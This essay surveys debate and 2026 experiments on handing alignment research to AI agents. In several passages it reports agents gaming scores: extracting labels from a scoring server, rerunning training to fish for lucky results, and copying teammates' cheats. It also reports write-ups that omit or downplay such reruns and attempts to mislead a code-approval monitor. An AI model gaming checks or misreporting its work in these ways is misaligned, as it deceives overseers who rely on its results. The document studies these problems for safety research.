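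Wentworth published his predictions in *Preregistration* (2022) before testing an air conditioner at home. He expected a second hose to increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Christiano predicted 33% to 43%. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), Wentworth reported that the increase was only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room had been about 13°F cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off. Compared with that baseline, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which is about the factor of two he had expected.

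This is mixed evidence for Wentworth's view of products. The correction is reasonable, but he chose it after seeing the result and told readers to be suspicious of it. One reader pointed out that the single-hose machine had already cooled the room as much as most people would want. The test is better evidence for a lesson Wentworth drew about metrics, that the one you choose will fail to measure what you meant it to, especially on the first try. He found the problem because he had also measured the room with the machine off, but an alignment team may have no such comparison for a safety metric.

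Wentworth believes that most products have flaws like this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched any item in his house, he would usually find a fault that he had missed and would have paid to avoid. He expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to have similar faults, because people don't know what to look for. A reader replied that people still gain enormously from relying on others instead of making everything themselves. That is a good argument for buying products, where an undetected fault usually does little harm, but a weaker one for delegating alignment work. Wentworth does think there is a significant chance that people could successfully hand most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

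### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Wentworth's story doesn't explain how errors would get past a careful team. Bowkis and colleagues, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out to explain this in May 2026. In the programme they consider, each generation of AI agents helps people do alignment research for the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be safe. They define "safe" as not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agent, and it helps with the work on its successor.

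Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming. The research programme might still fail to find a way to align the next agent, but people who knew it had failed could hold back. They are concerned with the case where people have no solution but believe they have one.

This could happen because alignment research involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though hardly anyone can define exactly what makes a picture show one. It is far harder to judge what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Scientists can be wrong for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and the idea was given up only after the Michelson–Morley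 experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That error did little harm, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake.

Human alignment researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents may produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and may later use concepts that people cannot follow. Once agents design their own alignment metrics, a flaw in one could affect all the research that relies on it.

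These are reasons to expect a problem, but they do not show how large it is. Agents already cheat and overstate their results on some research tasks, but people catch many of those errors fairly easily.

### Leike's answers to Pfau

Jacob Pfau, one of the four, had raised several of these objections in comments on Leike's January 2026 post. He argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. A field staffed by copies of one model, or by closely related models, would lose much of that protection. Leike agreed that this was a concern, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice shared errors and adjust the AI's instructions to avoid them. That would not help with errors that reviewers miss for the same reasons every time.

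Pfau's second objection was that every part of the research process involves small judgements, even seemingly clear-cut work such as writing code. An agent has to decide what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't feasibly check every such choice. Leike replied that most of these choices don't matter much. He is probably right, but reviewers still have to know which ones do. Even a seemingly trivial choice, such as the name of a file, could invalidate a test for scheming.

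Pfau also worried that training data would become a weaker guide as models surpassed human ability. Leike answered that a human-level automated researcher doesn't have to go far beyond human ability, so a laboratory can collect suitable data from its own alignment researchers. The automated researcher would then work out how to go much further. This largely answers the objection for the first such system, if the human researchers' judgements are sound, but leaves it open for later systems.

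Pfau replied that he was more worried about models becoming too good in ways nobody could inspect. A model that produced many papers' worth of work in a week might develop a sense of which ideas are promising without being able to explain it. People would then have to let that sense guide the research or give up much of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

### How sound studies can add up to a false assessment

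Even if every study is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of AI behaviour, for example that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong, and someone who had treated them as independent would be far too confident.

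As a second example, suppose each study reports "safe" with probability 0.8 if the AI is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming. Each "safe" report then doubles the odds that the AI is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent "safe" reports raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the AI is scheming.

Now suppose all the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each study reports "safe" with probability 0.8 whether or not the AI is scheming. The chance of ten "safe" reports is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%, if the AI is safe. If it is scheming, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1%. The remaining risk that the AI is scheming is 1.1 / (10.7 + 1.1), or about 9%.

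| Positive studies | Remaining risk if the studies are independent | Remaining risk with a 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

More studies of the same kind barely help, because they cannot bring the risk below 9.1%. Testing the assumption helps much more. If researchers could cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, ten positive studies would leave a risk of about 1.1%.

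In practice nobody would know the 10% figure, and people may not even know which assumptions the studies share. Some links appear only among groups of papers, not between any two of them. Links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at once. A laboratory could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, but it would have to trust the agent's choice.

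Scalable oversight does not yet solve this. Geoffrey Irving, another of the four, also co-wrote the 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other. Debate splits a claim into steps of a deductive argument, so a judge can reject the claim by finding one bad step. But a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain estimates whose errors are related, and some of the smaller questions still depend on judgements that experts disagree about. Splitting up the work still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how far this holds in alignment research.

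### Tests on problems with known answers

Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues propose tests where somebody already knows the answer, including tests of how well non-experts with AI help can judge work that experts understand. They would also have an agent take over halfway through a research project that people finished after the agent's training data ends. The agent would get the notes and code that existed at that point, and researchers could compare its progress with what people achieved. They could also test which training tasks make agents better at this kind of work.

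Other tests would measure how well agents combine evidence. Researchers could ask agents to predict sets of related events and check whether the predictions account for how the events are connected. They could also have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to preserve its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and researchers would score the first agent on how accurate the predictions were. People would then have far fewer studies to check and combine.

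In the most direct test of review, which resembles Carlsmith's test with planted mistakes, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would look for them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error get through and how serious they are. Finished research projects have a different advantage, since they can contain accidental mistakes that the researchers did not notice at the time.

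## What experiments with AI researchers have shown

Leike, Carlsmith and Wentworth argued mostly from analogies, invented examples and the record of human science. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave AI agents real research problems and judged the results. Some problems came with a score that the agents could try to raise, while others relied largely on experts' judgement. Other experiments studied the agents themselves, which bears on how far people could trust them with work that nobody can check.

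### Research with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. This means training a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that people can't supervise well.

In the main task, a model has to pick the better of two chatbot answers. A small model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a model about eight times its size learns from those labels. Let *W* be the weak model's accuracy, *S* the strong model's accuracy after this training, and *C* the accuracy it reaches when it learns from correct labels instead. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

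PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model was no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent started from a different, vaguely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see how each scored on the test questions, so some of their success may come from fitting those questions.

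Wen and colleagues then tried two of the best methods on judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chatbot task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of getting the model's own preferences was too crude, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

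The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it used that answer instead of the weak teacher's. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one test answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. But some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions of a different kind from the training examples, so they could pass the check researchers normally use to catch a method that has only learned the quirks of its data.

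Chen, Wen and Kirchner made cheating harder in their August study for Anthropic. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and an AI monitor had to approve their code before they could train a model.

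The score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the new training closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. This mean drops to zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, with the other seven problems in between.

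On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to an automated audit called Petri. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports Cotton-Barratt's point that much depends on what people choose to measure.

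Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven. However, the human researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people then refine them.

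Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. This is some evidence that they need little human research taste to make progress on a fixed set of benchmarks. But they mostly refined already published methods, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used one known technique.

In the test closest to Leike's plan, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The 65% result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for the audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

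An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. Other agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. None of the cheating became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots.

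Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they could have missed damage to abilities they didn't measure. Some new or rare kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmark for an agent to work on.

Overall, these experiments strongly support Leike and Carlsmith's view that AI can do alignment research that has a good score. The evidence is best for small models and short experiments. For production models, it consists of one method that made no clear difference and one promising early trial. Formally checkable work has gone even better. In 2026, OpenAI's models settled several famous mathematical problems with computer-checked proofs, which bears out Leike's optimism about theorem provers.

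The experiments give less reason to trust the scores themselves. Wentworth expects tricks like the agents' from any search for whatever satisfies an evaluator. But people caught many of these tricks, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. That supports Leike's principle that checking work is easier than producing it, at least while people can still follow the methods. Wen and colleagues expect the methods to become harder to follow if developers train agents only to get good results.

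### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no automatic score could settle. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. One of the original researchers then reviewed the result.

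Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents gave up on their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few times to build a detector, failed, and then argued that no detector of that kind could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

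The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. Evaluation seems to have been easier than generation here, but this is weak evidence. Both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One of the outside reviewing tools also recommended accepting early drafts.

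The reviewers easily found the faults in these papers, so this wasn't the convincing but mistaken research that Wentworth fears. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them. However, the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions. A laboratory that gave AI a new alignment problem would have no reviewers who already knew so much about the answer.

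Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted its results. The team repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so the result was not specific to Claude.

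The research group Epoch AI found more misleading behaviour. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a new way of training AI models that would match the gains from a recent human method neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains due to chance. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

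Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as more original than they were. Little in them was directly untrue, but a reader who relied on them would have reached the wrong conclusion. This is closer to Wentworth's worry, although Owen and Bye found the problem when they checked the work.

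Epoch's task did have a performance measure, so its result also qualifies the success of Anthropic's agents. A score does not guarantee progress when the task calls for a substantially new method. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still didn't match its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

The most recent models also have trouble with more ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that their successors did not meet Epoch's standard for employees either. These results may not hold for long. In November, in *AI R&D-relevant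 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the AI evaluation group METR reported that the abilities AI needs for this research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Epoch tested conceptual alignment research. Experiments could help answer even the question about personas. The results are moderately strong evidence against Leike's view in January that an automated alignment researcher was in sight, if that means a researcher that can handle open-ended projects. They also fit his own report of little progress on fuzzy tasks. They support Wentworth only slightly, because he predicts that AI will produce bad research that people accept, and in these experiments people rejected it.

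### Trust where nobody can check the work

If people can't judge a piece of research, they have to rely on what they know about the AI that produced it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade cheating, for example by writing code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report that the task was impossible. The faulty test is a little like a reviewer with a blind spot, who rejects good work and approves bad work.

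When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see their members' earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

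The habit also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started without any teammates' work. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

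This matters for automated alignment research because agents are likely to work in teams. Both of Anthropic's experiments let agents share their findings, and in one trial by Chen and colleagues, agents closed 23% of the safety gap with a shared forum and 17% without it. But if agents copy bad practices as readily as good ones, their mistakes will be related, a problem Bowkis and colleagues describe for safety assessments.

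Vaid's results may not apply to all models or kinds of work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

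Another way to decide how far to trust an AI is interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing and why. If researchers understood this completely, people might be able to tell whether an AI researcher was honest without having to judge its research. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for such an understanding, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained in December that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already uses some interpretability tools for monitoring, but its interpretability team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

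One reason for the change is that AI models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. In the August study, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal its misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The study's 2.4% cheating rate is therefore less reassuring for the future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

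This evidence moderately favours Wentworth and Bowkis and colleagues over Carlsmith, who hopes that an AI's good behaviour on work people can check will justify trusting it with work they can't. Vaid's agents ran on the same model under the same rule against cheating, but most of them broke the rule once they saw that a cheat had succeeded. Carlsmith could fairly reply that Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and that Vaid learned this from the kind of experiment Carlsmith wants automated researchers to run in huge numbers.
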